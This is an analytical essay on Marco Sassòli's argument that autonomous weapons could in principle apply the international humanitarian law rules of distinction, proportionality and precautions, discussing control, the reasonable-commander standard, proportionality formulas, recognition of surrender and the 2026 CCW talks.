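# Marco Sassòli on whether autonomous weapons can apply distinction, proportionality and precautions

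## The three targeting rules and Sassòli's conditional answer

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its targeting rules determine whom and what an attacker may strike, how much harm to civilians the attacker may accept, and what precautions the attacker must take before striking. Their drafters had human attackers in mind. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and lawyers disagree about whether its attacks could comply with these rules. Marco Sassòli, professor of international law at the University of Geneva, argued in 2014 that in principle they could, if certain technical conditions are met and States agree on how to interpret certain rules.

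Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, an article in the journal *International Law Studies*, set out the argument at length. A shorter version, in seven numbered points, appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of a meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in Geneva in March 2014 with government experts from 21 States and 13 independent experts. In May of that year he spoke to States at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, his subject there was the advantages and problems of autonomous weapons compared with other weapon systems. His textbook followed in 2019, a 600-page work on the controversies of IHL, as the Geneva Academy's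 *Marco Sassòli Focuses in his new IHL Book on Controversies* (2019) describes it. For the second edition, Sassòli (2024), in *International Humanitarian Law*, added a section on "meaningful human control" over lethal autonomous weapons. He also discussed the rules that constrain these weapons in a podcast interview with Gaeta and Spadaro, in *Are lethal autonomous weapons compatible with the law of war?*

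### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The one above matches the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025, with an executive summary added in March 2026. Designers store a "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or other signals, and the weapon fires when the readings match the profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. This does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, as do the close-in guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that only steers itself does not fit, nor does software that advises a human who makes the decision.

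Sassòli's 2014 article started from a narrower category, weapons that "can learn or adapt" their functioning as circumstances change. Ideally, Sassòli wrote, such a weapon would select and engage targets in an open, unstructured and dynamic environment. No weapon could do that in 2014, though he reported agreement that one might within twenty years. His argument is therefore about machines that would operate among soldiers, civilians and changing battle plans, rather than simpler cases such as a ship's gun destroying a missile over empty sea, which can clearly be lawful. Some weapons may already be moving in that direction. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though no military has deployed them widely.

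### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The three rules have their main treaty text in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Articles 48, 51 and 52 set out the first rule, distinction. Under Article 48, the parties must always tell combatants apart from civilians, and military objectives apart from civilian objects, and they may direct their operations only at the combatants and the military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation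 offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian bridge can therefore become a military objective when an armoured column is about to cross it. Attackers must also spare anyone *hors de combat*, which means out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. An attack on a military objective can be lawful even if it kills civilians, but Article 51(5)(b) prohibits it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how the attack turned out. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

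Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. If it becomes clear after the launch that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Where circumstances permit, the attacker must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect.

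### Three conditions

Sassòli argues that autonomous weapons may bring better respect for IHL if they can perceive the information the law requires, can apply the law to that information, and will not do anything their human creators did not want them to do. In the Red Cross summary, he writes only that he "cannot exclude" that a machine could one day meet the first two conditions.

Sassòli's argument also depends on a claim about existing law and a demand on States. The legal claim is that targeting decisions do not call for subjective value judgments of a kind no machine could make. If that is wrong, the conclusion fails however good the engineering is. The demand is that States agree on how several rules work when a machine carries out an attack within parameters that humans have set in advance. Without that agreement, even if a capable machine existed, nobody could say with confidence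 whether a given use of it was lawful.

### Why control is a legal matter

Sassòli's first assumption in the Red Cross summary is about control, and he labels it technical. He assumes that even weapons that learn cannot do what their creators do not want, or at least that engineers can limit their autonomy in this respect. He needs this assumption because only human beings are addressees of IHL, so a machine cannot owe a duty or answer for breaking one. (States and armed groups have duties too, but the ICRC position paper points out that these are abstract entities that act only through human decisions.) People must therefore remain responsible for an attack that a machine carries out, and Sassòli thinks they can do so only if it is always possible to predict what the machine will do.

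A soldier who ignores his orders and shoots a prisoner has broken a rule that binds him personally, and a court can try him. If a weapon departs from its program and shoots a prisoner, no person has broken the rule in this way, because the programmer did not want the act and the commander could not have foreseen it. The rule depends on there being such a person, and better sensors would not provide one. A weapon could in theory recognise targets better than any soldier and still fail Sassòli's test for this reason alone.

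Some lawyers wonder whether the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57 means that a human must plan and decide each attack. Sassòli replies that the planners may be far away in time and place, as long as they define the parameters and make sure that the weapon complies with them and has the information it needs to apply them. Part of the legal burden therefore falls on people who work in peacetime, perhaps years before any war, when most of IHL does not yet apply. He suggests that IHL should cover all conduct by which a State aims to produce effects during an armed conflict. In any case, he adds, a State that uses a weapon whose peacetime programming disregards IHL has failed to take feasible precautions from the moment the conflict starts. He admits that individual criminal responsibility is trickier.

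Sassòli's condition is best read as requiring that people be able to predict the limits of the weapon's behaviour, so that whatever it strikes falls within the parameters they set. Taken strictly, the wording would require them to foresee every strike. No autonomous weapon could meet that requirement, since its user by definition does not know which object will trigger it, and Sassòli clearly believes that some could be lawful. Sassòli also accepts in the 2014 article that technical failures may occur, so an occasional malfunction presumably does not violate the condition.

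Even on this milder reading, the techniques most likely to satisfy the first two conditions put the third in doubt. A robotics specialist told the 2014 meeting that robots become less predictable as their designers give them more power to decide. Darren Ansell, who spoke there on research into machine decision-making, explained that all safety-critical aircraft software then in operation was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. Many of the better-performing techniques for classifying objects and planning actions were unpredictable, some used random processes, and regulators had no way to certify them for use in weapons release. Machine perception has improved enormously since then, but much of the improvement has come from machine learning, whose workings are hard to inspect.

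At the same meeting, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who had reported to the UN on these weapons, argued that a machine's conduct may be unpredictable even if nothing in it is random, because its surroundings are too complex for anyone to foresee every interaction. He expected commanders to plead that "the machine did it" and judges to sympathise. Heyns and Sassòli both start from the premise that responsibility depends on control. Sassòli assumes that designers and planners can secure enough control in advance, whereas Heyns concluded that States have a duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack, and that using these weapons without clear accountability would be unlawful.

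### Opaque and learning systems

The ICRC position paper gives a reason, which does not depend on responsibility, why a weapon might be prohibited if Sassòli's assumption fails. Customary IHL, the unwritten law that binds all States, bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that if a system is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the user cannot direct it either, and using it amounts to "blind firing". The worry is greatest for systems that keep learning after an attack has begun, because they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee.

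It is a little unclear how firmly the ICRC holds this view. In the body of the paper, opacity makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature. In the executive summary it "potentially" does so, and the ICRC concludes that learning-based systems with emergent behaviour, such as complex swarms, would "likely" be indiscriminate. The cautious wording is easier to defend, because the ban on indiscriminate weapons depends on whether the user can direct the weapon and limit its effects. Being able to predict the weapon's behaviour bears directly on that, while being able to explain it matters mainly as a reason to trust the prediction. An image classifier whose inner workings nobody can follow may still have a known error rate. Its user can predict its behaviour fairly well if its software stays fixed after testing and it operates only in conditions like those of the tests.

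The ICRC reasonably replies that war seldom resembles the test range. Enemies use hacking, spoofing and disguise, and experts at the 2014 meeting knew of no standard method for testing autonomous systems. Sassòli's control condition therefore looks attainable for a fixed system in a narrow setting. It is much harder to meet for a weapon that keeps changing its own behaviour during the attack, unless its designers can keep its learning within strict limits. He allowed for that possibility when he wrote of limiting autonomy, but it remains an assumption.

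### Technical questions, unclear law and legal bars

The subtitle of Sassòli's article lists two categories, "Open Technical Questions and Legal Issues to be Clarified", and his critics add a third, real legal bars. Keeping the three apart helps because they call for different remedies.

An open technical question is about what machines can do, such as whether a sensor can recognise a soldier who is surrendering. Engineers will settle it by building and testing. A legal issue to be clarified arises where a rule exists but States have not agreed how it applies when a machine carries out the attack. One example is whether IHL applies to a programmer in peacetime, which more testing would not resolve. A legal bar is a rule that would forbid a use of autonomous weapons however good the technology became. If the law required a human to make each targeting judgment personally, that would be a legal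 bar.

A single dispute can contain more than one of these. A particular weapon's predictability can be measured, at least roughly, but it is for States to clarify how much predictability IHL requires. The ban on indiscriminate weapons then excludes any design that falls short of its standard, though a more controllable successor might pass. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits how, when and where militaries may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket prohibition of existing or near-future ones. The ICRC, too, applies the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons only to some autonomous weapons. It asks for a new treaty to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

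### What States had agreed by late 2026

Clarification is up to States, and they have been slow to provide it. The main forum is the CCW, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. According to the Italian Delegation's *Italy’s Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025), the CCW's expert group had a mandate to agree on elements of an instrument by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed that the review conference in Geneva in November 2026 open negotiations on rules. Instead, ABC News reported, the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, likewise reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

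Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the last nights of the conference. At one stage the draft provided for an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Campaigners saw this as dilution, but it would have been close to what Sassòli asked for, which was agreement on the meaning of existing rules. The final text does not secure that agreement. It provides only for States to elaborate "an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, regards the outcome as a defeat.

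Sassòli asked for agreement on interpretation by every State that uses these weapons, and between States, which is less demanding than a treaty. But Russia and the United States, which Løvold blames for the weak text, are among the leading developers of such weapons, so an interpretation they rejected would not meet Sassòli's requirement, however many other countries accepted it.

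## Whether targeting law requires a commander's subjective judgment

Lawyers usually judge a targeting decision by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available at the time. This test seems to count against Sassòli's claim about subjective value judgments because it refers to a person.

### The reasonable military commander

The phrase does not appear in Additional Protocol I. Lawyers and armed forces developed it to review the forecasts of harm and advantage that the treaty requires. A Geneva Centre for Security Policy chapter, *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2024), treats it as the current standard for targeting decisions and cites the American and Canadian military manuals, among others.

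A well-known judicial version of the reasonable-person test comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted the commander of the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. For proportionality, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the perpetrator's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They took a similar approach to distinction: according to the ICTY's own summary, where a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

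The Galić test applies a reasonable person's judgment to the information available to the attacker, so hindsight does not count. An attacker who sincerely thought that destroying one machine-gun post justified sixty civilian deaths would fail it. When lawyers call the standard "subjective", they may mean only that it depends on what the attacker could know, and a machine also has limited information at the moment of attack.

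"Reasonable commander" can mean at least three things. It can be an objective standard, which a court applies to the attack regardless of what the commander thought. It can be a margin of discretion, because reasonable commanders disagree about close cases and any answer within that range is lawful. Or it can require a personal value judgment, in which case someone must personally weigh civilian lives against the military advantage, and an attack without that weighing is unlawful even if every commander would have ordered it. Only the third meaning would legally bar autonomous weapons. A court can apply an objective standard to a machine's attack, and discretion lets commanders choose among acceptable answers without requiring a new choice for each attack.

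Legal writers often conflate these meanings. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, cites the Red Cross commentary on the Additional Protocols for the view that proportionality is inherently subjective and leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment. Vestner cites the same commentary for the view that the evaluation must not be simply subjective but rest on good faith and common sense. Both can be right if the commentary is about discretion. Dorsey also quotes the lawyers Henderson and Reece, who call the standard "objective but qualified", which fits the Galić test well.

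A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, reports that States and courts have been inconsistent on this question. It says a fully objective approach has been constantly rejected in air warfare because it would burden pilots too heavily and expose them to more danger. Remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft have no pilot aboard. If protecting pilots was the reason for deferring to the attacker's own view, there is less reason to defer when a machine attacks.

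Sassòli's seven-point summary of 2014 does not mention the reasonable commander. His October 2023 post for the Lieber Institute, *Assessing the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, gives some idea of his view, although it is not about autonomous weapons. In it he, too, judges an attack by the attacker's evaluation beforehand. To check proportionality, an investigator would have to know how important the target was to the attacker's plans and what the attacker's intelligence indicated about civilian harm. Armies keep both secret. He blames this secrecy, rather than any controversy over the law, for the difficulty of judging Israeli attacks in Gaza. He does not settle how far a commander's own values may count, but he treats the evaluation as something that an outsider with the right documents could check, which is consistent with his view that the standard is objective.

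### Sassòli's premises

His argument about judgment, as he gives it in the summary, runs roughly as follows:

1. Targeting law depends on an objective assessment of facts and does not require subjective value judgments.
2. Machines cannot make subjective value judgments, but they might be able to apply objective criteria to facts.
3. The need for judgment therefore does not, in principle, rule out autonomous weapons.

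Several authors and military manuals describe targeting decisions as subjective, and Sassòli asks whether they are describing an "unfortunate reality" or stating a norm. Someone can report that judges often give different sentences for similar crimes without thinking that the law requires each judge to follow personal taste. Similarly, Sassòli accepts that commanders' decisions vary with the person, but he thinks the law should make them as objective as possible.

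This reply is stronger against academic authors than against military manuals. A manual is partly a State's statement of what it takes the law to be, and State practice can help show what a treaty means. Vestner finds that States tend to remain committed to a subjective or semi-subjective standard of proportionality. He reads the American manual of July 2023 as resting on the commander's good faith in light of the information available at the time. Sassòli cannot dismiss that as only a description of how soldiers behave. But a rule that protects a commander's honest estimate from hindsight gives the commander a margin of discretion, and it does not forbid basing the estimate on criteria fixed in advance. The manuals therefore give limited support to the idea that the law requires a commander's personal judgment.

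In his own summary, Sassòli hopes that programmers' needs will lead to the clarification of many rules that are still vague and "whose protective utility depends upon subjective value judgments". If the protection these rules give now depends on such judgments, the first premise does not accurately describe how the law works today. It is more plausible as a claim that the treaty permits a more objective interpretation and that civilians would be safer under it. States could adopt that interpretation, but Sassòli cannot assume that they already have.

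Sassòli's second premise, which most of his opponents also took for granted, was that machines cannot make value judgments. Kwik et al. report that sceptics usually point to the many subjective variables in targeting decisions and to the limits of today's narrow AI. Those limits are technical, and a more capable system might overcome them. Developers can now train a model on examples of human decisions, and it will rank different kinds of outcomes without anyone having written a rule for ranking them. People may dispute whether this counts as judgment, but for Sassòli's purposes it matters more whether the results stay within the range the law allows and whether a person can answer for them.

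### The proportionality formula

Sassòli thinks it would be desirable for States to agree on a formula for proportionality, with indicators of what an attacker should and should not take into account. He wants it for human operators as well as autonomous weapons. Each attack would still need its own assessment, but he does not see why it should be subjective.

Vestner describes a 2022 computational model by Tomasz Zurek and others that shows what such a formula might look like. The harm side covers civilian deaths, physical and mental injury, and damage to civilian objects. The military side includes ground gained, disruption of the enemy, the safety of the attacker's own forces and the effect on enemy morale. The model assigns each value a number for its relative importance, factors in probabilities, and compares the two sides.

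Many lawyers think no such comparison is possible, because lives and military advantage share no common unit. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Vestner quotes, likened them to apples and oranges and called the comparison an art. According to the American manual, the comparison is often between unlike quantities and values, so it may not lend itself to quantitative analysis.

To illustrate the objection, suppose two commanders, A and B, are each considering an attack on the same bridge. Both expect the attack to kill six civilians and delay an enemy brigade by one day. A thinks the delay is worth the deaths and would attack, but B thinks the deaths are excessive and would not. Neither is mistaken about the facts, so better intelligence would not resolve their disagreement.

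Suppose a formula scores the delay at 10 points and gives each expected death a weight *w*, so that the harm is excessive when 6*w* is greater than 10, or when *w* is above about 1.67. A's decision fits a weight of 1.5, which puts the harm at 9 points, and B's fits a weight of 2, which puts it at 12. The formula makes each commander's reasoning explicit and would keep it consistent from one attack to the next. But someone has to choose the weight, which is a value judgment.

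This does not refute Sassòli's position, since States would not need to find a single correct weight. They could agree on the range of weights a reasonable commander might hold. If that range ran from 1 to 3, every reasonable commander would accept up to three expected deaths for the day's delay, none would accept more than ten, and they could disagree about anything from four to ten. A weapon using a weight of 3 would attack only where all of them would agree that the harm was not excessive. It would comply with the rule without reproducing anyone's personal judgment, though it would not carry out some attacks that a human commander could lawfully order.

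States would still have to agree on the range and on how to score a day's delay. Vestner notes that a Red Cross meeting of experts in 2016 tried to clarify what "excessive" means but did not achieve much. He adds that States like to keep the law indeterminate because that gives them more freedom to act, though allies who fight together may gradually settle on shared values.

Sassòli also concedes that producers of genuinely autonomous weapons will face a "perhaps insurmountable difficulty" in modelling the infinite variety of possible situations and choosing indicators for them. The bridge in the example had only one kind of harm and one kind of advantage, but a real bridge may carry the water main of the town beyond it or be the only way out for people fleeing the fighting. Dorsey argues that civilian harm includes mental injury, displacement and lost livelihoods, and that existing tools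 for estimating it often leave out secondary explosions and other knock-on effects. Producers would have to decide which of these to count, and a weapon that applied its formula perfectly could still get the answer wrong if they had left out something relevant, such as the water main.

An objective standard is not necessarily computable. A standard is objective if the right answer does not depend on the opinions of the person deciding, and computable if a procedure can produce the answer from inputs that someone can specify. Courts apply an objective standard when they decide whether a driver went too fast for the weather, but they have no formula that covers every road and storm. Proportionality could be like that. Sassòli's first premise would then be true, but a programmed weapon would still be unable to apply the rule outside a limited set of situations.

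A model that learns from past decisions might not need an explicit formula, but its users would find it harder to tell which considerations had produced a given result. That makes Sassòli's condition about control harder to meet. An explicit formula is easier to inspect but more likely to omit a relevant consideration.

### What quantification does to the rules

Vestner argues that targeting is already becoming more quantitative. To use AI systems in targeting, armed forces must turn open-ended rules into parameters, and he expects a standard of statistical certainty to replace that of the reasonable commander. This is a prediction about armed forces, and he does not claim that the law requires the change. He credits Sassòli with first suggesting that such systems might clarify the law, and sets out which parts of it are likely to change.

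His clearest example is doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, but doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Vestner suggests that an army could set a threshold, such as 80% certainty that the person is not a civilian, and that it could never go below 50%. This would be more definite than the present rule and make its consequences easier to see. If a weapon attacked a hundred people at exactly 80% certainty, and its probabilities were accurate, about twenty of them would be civilians, and statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable.

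Quantifying a rule can change its substance. A wounded soldier's protection may depend partly on whether the soldier intends to keep fighting. Vestner expects armies that use algorithms either to disregard intent or to infer it from behaviour. The resulting rule would be easier to apply but would protect a somewhat different group of people. This goes beyond the clarification of existing rules that Sassòli hoped for.

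Vestner thinks a separate body of targeting law could develop for computers alone, but he considers it more likely that people will also come to use the numbers in their own decisions. Sassòli wanted roughly this from a formula that applies to both humans and computers.

Dorsey regards the same development as a danger. Her article is about decision-support systems, which advise a human commander, rather than autonomous weapons. She traces the American military's faith in measurement to the Vietnam War, when the Hamlet Evaluation System scored the progress of pacification from data that were often subjective or manipulated. She also discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the closest precedent for a proportionality formula. This was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher authority. The military did not intend it as a legal limit,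 but Dorsey argues that it anchored commanders' sense of what was acceptable. The Pentagon had officially dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly objects that AI decision support replaces the qualitative judgments IHL demands with statistical inference.

The cut-off value is an imperfect test of Sassòli's proposal, because it determined when commanders had to refer a decision upwards, whereas his formula would include the military advantage of the particular attack. Still, the episode gives some reason to fear that commanders will treat any official number as permission, and a better formula would not obviously prevent this. The risk is greatest where a human is supposed to check the result. If a weapon applies the formula alone, the number cannot bias a commander's judgment, but the decision depends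 entirely on it.

Dorsey's claims about technology are weaker. She writes that algorithmic systems will always lack the flexibility to handle the qualitative side of military decisions, and she cites studies in which language models missed subtle meanings. Models have improved too quickly for such studies to establish what models can never do. Her legal argument does not depend on this claim, because she holds that proportionality is a contextual judgment for which a human must remain accountable, and that would be so even if a machine judged well.

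The reasonable-commander standard may also shift as systems that sort battlefield data become more common. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* points out that these systems change what information counts as "available" to a commander. It raises the question of whether a commander who fails to understand or use them could fall short of the law. If so, a reasonable commander would be expected to consult such systems, but it would not follow that a system could meet the standard itself.

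Quantification could make targeting decisions easier to investigate, which bears on Sassòli's complaint about Gaza. In discussing Gaza, he proposed that armies record the factual basis for their targeting decisions and publish the records after some time, which the law does not oblige them to do. Christof Heyns expected at the 2014 ICRC meeting that autonomous weapons would record their every move. A weapon that used an explicit formula could also record the expected deaths, the assumed advantage and the weight applied. Investigators could then see whether the weapon had followed A's view of the bridge or B's, which they can rarely do with a human commander.

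### Whether a person must do the weighing

Some critics think the law requires a person to make the judgment, even if a machine could reach an acceptable answer. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, argued at the 2014 meeting that Article 57 contains an implicit requirement for moral reasoning. On his reading, commanders must think morally about the potential harm to civilians in every attack and weigh it against military necessity. He defines moral reasoning as seeing a situation from conflicting perspectives, weighing incomparable values and choosing a course of action for which one can take responsibility. He thinks algorithms cannot do this and could at best approximate human choices.

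Article 57 lists practical duties and does not mention moral reasoning, which weakens Asaro's case that it creates a legal bar. A commander who follows a legal adviser's estimate to the letter only to avoid a court martial has presumably not broken it. Asaro also remarks that the drafters did not envision a machine making such a decision and that people now ought to consider whether it is acceptable. That is a good reason to discuss new law, but it does little to show that the existing treaty forbids it. The part of his definition about responsibility is harder to dismiss, and Sassòli accepts a version of it, insisting that humans must remain responsible for what the weapon does.

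The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a more legal version of the objection. The summary of the 2014 meeting treated the problem as largely technical, stating that software capable of the necessary qualitative judgments was impossible with the technology of the time and unlikely in the foreseeable future. The ICRC's 2025 position paper makes a claim that does not depend on the state of technology. It states that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that the rules require context-specific assessments.

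Sassòli agrees that only humans have duties under IHL. If he differs from the ICRC, it is over whether someone who sets parameters in advance has made the necessary assessment. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to strike armoured vehicles on a bridge tonight, but only if its estimate of civilian deaths is three or fewer. She knows the bridge and her own plans, and she has already made the value judgment. It would be strange to claim that no human assessed the attack. A programmer who fixed the same limit years earlier, for any bridge in any war, also made a value judgment, but did not assess any particular attack.

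Johansen (2018), in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, starts from the reasonable commander's discretion and reaches a position between the two. She argues that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but that it is unsettled where. That makes the dispute mainly a legal question to clarify. Article 57 sets no time limit, which helps Sassòli's case, since a commander can plan an attack hours or days before a weapon carries it out. But its duties fall on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and those words are hard to read as covering a programmer who had no attack in mind.

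## What a weapon must perceive and know to apply distinction and proportionality

A commander who sets a weapon's limits hours before it strikes relies on the weapon to detect what she cannot see. Sassòli's second technical assumption, in his summary for the 2014 ICRC meeting, is that it is "not technically impossible" for a robot to one day match the average soldier at telling lawful targets from protected people. He does not predict that anyone will build such a robot, and he compares it with an average soldier rather than a perfect one.

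Sassòli calls perception the main challenge, though the weapon would also have to apply IHL to what it perceives. The summary gives no reason, but one follows from his view of the law. If the rules call for an objective assessment of facts, much of the difficulty lies in getting the facts. The rule against shooting a soldier who has surrendered is easy to state, but to apply it, a machine must work out from images, sound and movement whether a man half hidden behind a wall has surrendered. In his 2014 article, Sassòli wrote that the weapon's sensors should identify legitimate targets and "hopefully" also the civilians whom an attack might harm incidentally.

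In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, were already optimistic about sensors. They pointed out that modern sensors could measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its propulsion and materials, intercept its emissions and watch it for long periods. They recalled that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

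But having surrendered is a legal status rather than a physical fact like climbing. In *Targeting people* (2019), the British advocacy group Article 36 doubts that the categories that sensors and algorithms use match those of the law. It discusses "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men who show characteristics that analysts associate with terrorism. Although people take part in every such strike, critics object that the characteristics don't correspond to the legal definitions of whom an attacker may target, so a civilian may fit the pattern.

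### Surrender and wounds

Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan G. Wood, who studies the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, emphasises the word "clearly". Soldiers who want to surrender have to make it plain, for instance by laying down their arms and raising their hands, so attackers don't have to guess their intentions. An aircraft can signal surrender by waggling its wings, and a ship by lowering its flag. Wood reports that machines can reliably recognise patterns like these and that some autonomous platforms already do.

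The ICRC replies that the law has no single agreed way of surrendering. For example, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it only as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it could look similar to a sensor.

The white flag is the easier problem because States could agree on what it means, and until they do, designers can make a weapon hold fire whenever it sees one. The weapon would then spare some lawful targets, and some enemies would exploit this, as Schmitt and Thurnher say they have done for centuries against human soldiers. The rifle is harder because the machine has to tell two movements apart within moments, and an agreement among States would not help. A soldier who waits to see where the rifle goes may die, but a robot has no survival instinct and, as Sassòli notes, can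 delay force until it has established that the target is legitimate. Being able to wait helps less if the machine is protecting people nearby.

Wounded soldiers may give no signal. The ICRC describes soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy line for medical care, and it notes that a person's status can change within seconds. Wood stresses that the law protects wounded soldiers only if their wounds have left them unable to defend themselves. He adds that the attacker's duty depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is helpless, but a pilot strafing the same trench from a fast jet cannot, so the law does not require the pilot to know it.

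Sassòli writes that even against declared enemy forces, autonomous weapons must be able to sense who surrenders or is otherwise *hors de combat* before anyone may deploy them. The preceding argument therefore does not extend to the choice of weapon, and an army cannot lighten its duties by buying weapons that sense less. Wood is more permissive. He thinks armed forces may sometimes use highly limited systems on critical missions, and he would rule them out only case by case.

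Sassòli's condition looks like the safer reading, partly because attackers may not deny quarter, meaning they may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise defenceless people could violate this rule, particularly in swarms, because the weapons would keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight. An army that knowingly used such a swarm could hardly excuse those strikes by saying that the swarm could not recognise the wounded.

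### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they do may depend on their intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he wants them for personal gain and loses it if he is helping the enemy, though the theft may look identical on camera in both cases.

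They would look identical to a sentry as well, and the law requires the sentry to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Wood builds on this rule by pointing out that in civil wars where fighters wear no uniform and many civilians carry guns, soldiers often have to hold fire until someone commits a hostile act. A machine could follow the same policy, attacking only people who direct weapons at friendly troops or protected persons. It would miss lookouts, people who call in mortar strikes by mobile phone, and people who lay roadside bombs. Sparing these people would put the attacker at some military disadvantage, but it would not violate distinction.

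A weapon with such a policy must detect hard cases but need not resolve all of them. If it confidently labels a broom as a rifle, it won't apply the rule on doubt. Its makers would therefore have to test its estimates of its own uncertainty as carefully as its identifications. Wood treats recognizing armed people as largely a matter of object recognition, which is fair for someone firing at a patrol but less obviously true of a shopkeeper who raises a gun at looters just as the patrol comes round the corner.

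### The limits of 2014 and the weapons of 2026

In 2014 Sassòli thought it "may be wise" to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no proportionality assessment is required and the enemy consists of declared hostile forces in a high-intensity conflict. He guessed it would take some time before armies could use them in counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. He proposed these limits "for the time being", until there was evidence of revolutionary technical developments.

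Some of that technology already exists. In *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems Under International Humanitarian Law*, Amoroso writes that recent advances in robotics and AI have made autonomous target selection feasible and that armed forces already have working systems. According to Wood, machines can already judge whether clothing matches an enemy uniform, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used various increasingly autonomous systems. By contrast, the discussion summary from the 2014 Red Cross meeting described visual recognition as improving but unreliable.

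Armed forces still mostly use autonomous weapons for simpler tasks. The ICRC reports in the March 2026 version of its paper that these weapons typically target missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that operators supervise almost all of the weapons and can intervene. Mistakes are possible even in these tasks. Wood mentions that anti-tank weapons may attack farm machinery, and that anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, may strike a civilian radar station.

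Practice in 2026 is thus still fairly close to what Sassòli advised, though the ICRC sees the constraints loosening as armies develop swarms and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Commanders have their own reasons for keeping an operator in charge, so the caution of armed forces does not prove that machines can do no more. But a good record against missiles at sea is little evidence of how a weapon would respond to a wounded man in a village.

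### Whether the weapon itself must distinguish

Wood argues more broadly that critics have misread the principle of distinction, which binds attackers rather than their equipment. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a child, so the person who drops it has to choose the place and time accordingly. Schmitt and Thurnher had made much the same point in 2013. They argued that armed forces could lawfully use a weapon wholly unable to distinguish against tanks in a remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, as long as they could keep it within that area and, arguably, within a set time. How much a machine must perceive therefore depends on how far its users have already ruled out the presence of civilians and civilian objects.

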